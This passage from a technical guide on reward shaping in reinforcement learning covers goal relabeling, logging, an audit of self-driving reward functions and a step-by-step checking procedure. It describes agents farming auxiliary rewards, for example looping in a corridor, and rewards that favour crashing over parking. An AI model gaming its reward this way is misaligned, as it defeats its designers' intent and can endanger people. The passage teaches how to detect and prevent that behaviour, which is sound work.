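A designer can also make success easier to find without adding any reward. Demonstrations show the agent a successful route, but someone has to perform the task or write a program that can. Knox and colleagues cite standard textbook advice to build knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's starting policy or value estimates.

Designers can also start the agent close to the goal and move the starting point back as it improves. In the earlier task with one right choice out of four at each move, this cuts the episodes needed from about $4^n$ to about $4n$, just as hints did. Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking agents learned much faster when some attempts began partway through the task. But designers can't always place an agent where they like.

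When the task is to reach a chosen goal, the program can relabel failed attempts. If the agent aims for cell 8 but ends in cell 3, the program stores the attempt as a success at reaching cell 3. The agent learns to reach many cells and can use what it learns to reach cell 8 later. Relabeling works only when the designer can describe success as reaching a goal and can tell the agent which goal to aim for.

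None of these methods gives the agent an auxiliary reward to farm. An agent can still exploit mistakes in the task reward.

### What to log and compare

The designer should log the discounted task return, each auxiliary reward and the episode length separately, because success rate alone doesn't reveal an agent that delays finishing.

High auxiliary reward with low task reward is normal early in training, because a healthy learner also collects auxiliary reward before its first success. A single reading can therefore mislead, and the better test is whether task return eventually rises. In three runs of the corridor key task, Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded 100% of the time with the farming warning turned off and 71% with it on. On simulated running tasks, which had no definition of success, the warning appeared after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful rewards.

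The next check is to train agents with and without the auxiliary reward, several times each. Liu and colleagues did a version of this with programming tasks, adding a reward for code that ran without errors. With the training method GDPO, errors fell on all four test sets, but the share of tests passed also fell, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. With another method, GRPO, the share passed rose on three of the four sets. Whether an added reward appears to help can therefore depend on the training method.

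If agents without shaping never succeed, comparing them with shaped agents can't show how much better the shaped agents might have done. The designer can instead continue training the shaped agent on task reward alone. A quick improvement suggests that the auxiliary reward was holding the agent back.

Knox and colleagues recommend taking an episode with unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

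### The audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues turned this and other tests into eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving. They found that 13 definitely used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A car trained with a lane-change penalty may hesitate to move away from an erratic pedestrian.

They examined ten papers in detail, often with help from the original researchers. Eight of the papers used shaping, but none of those eight described its shaping rewards separately from its task reward or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy. All eight research teams that explained their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error.

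Knox and colleagues could use the reward functions from nine papers to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher return.

They then asked how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and crashing earns −90. Driving and parking are equal when the chance $p$ of completing the trip satisfies

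$$10p - 90(1-p) = 0,$$

so $p = 0.9$. With 10-kilometre trips and crashes at the halfway point, that means one crash every 95 kilometres. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 1,000,000. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game. The most cautious would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes.

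These calculations show which behaviour the rewards favour, but the trained cars may have behaved differently. The checks also require judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving, and reports finding no automatic alternative.

They are easy to apply to the original five-cell corridor, with a hint of 1 for each step forward and $\gamma = 0.99$:

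| Check | Result in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Is there shaping without a guarantee? | Yes, the reward for stepping forward |
| Does the reward rank behaviour as people would? | No, looping returns 51.2 and finishing 13.6 |
| Does it accept the right amount of risk? | Doesn't apply, since every move has a certain result |
| Does it have a loophole? | Yes, from cell 3 one lap before finishing raises the return from 11 to about 11.8 |
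| Does it leave out something that matters? | Possibly, since only discounting makes the agent hurry |
| Does it count anything twice? | Yes, the last step earns both a hint and the goal reward |
| Did trial and error set it? | A hint of 0.2 would pass a trial here but fail at $\gamma = 0.999$ |
| Is the description complete? | Only if it gives $\gamma$, since finishing is best at 0.95 |

### A procedure, cheapest steps first

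1. Write down the task reward, each auxiliary reward, the discount factor and every way an episode can end.
2. Calculate the shaped return for finishing, looping, waiting, quitting early and taking the most rewarding detour. If finishing doesn't win, change the reward before training.
3. Run a script that completes the task in the real environment, and record its task return and shaped return.
4. Train one agent briefly, with separate logs for each reward. If its shaped return is higher than the script's but its task return is lower, it is farming. If both are lower and have stopped rising, it is probably stuck.
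5. Watch the episodes with the most auxiliary reward. Remove any odd behaviour from the record and recalculate the return.
6. Continue training the agent on task reward alone.
7. Train several new agents with and without each auxiliary reward, and compare their task returns.
8. Repeat the checks after changing the discount factor, the learning algorithm or the length of training.
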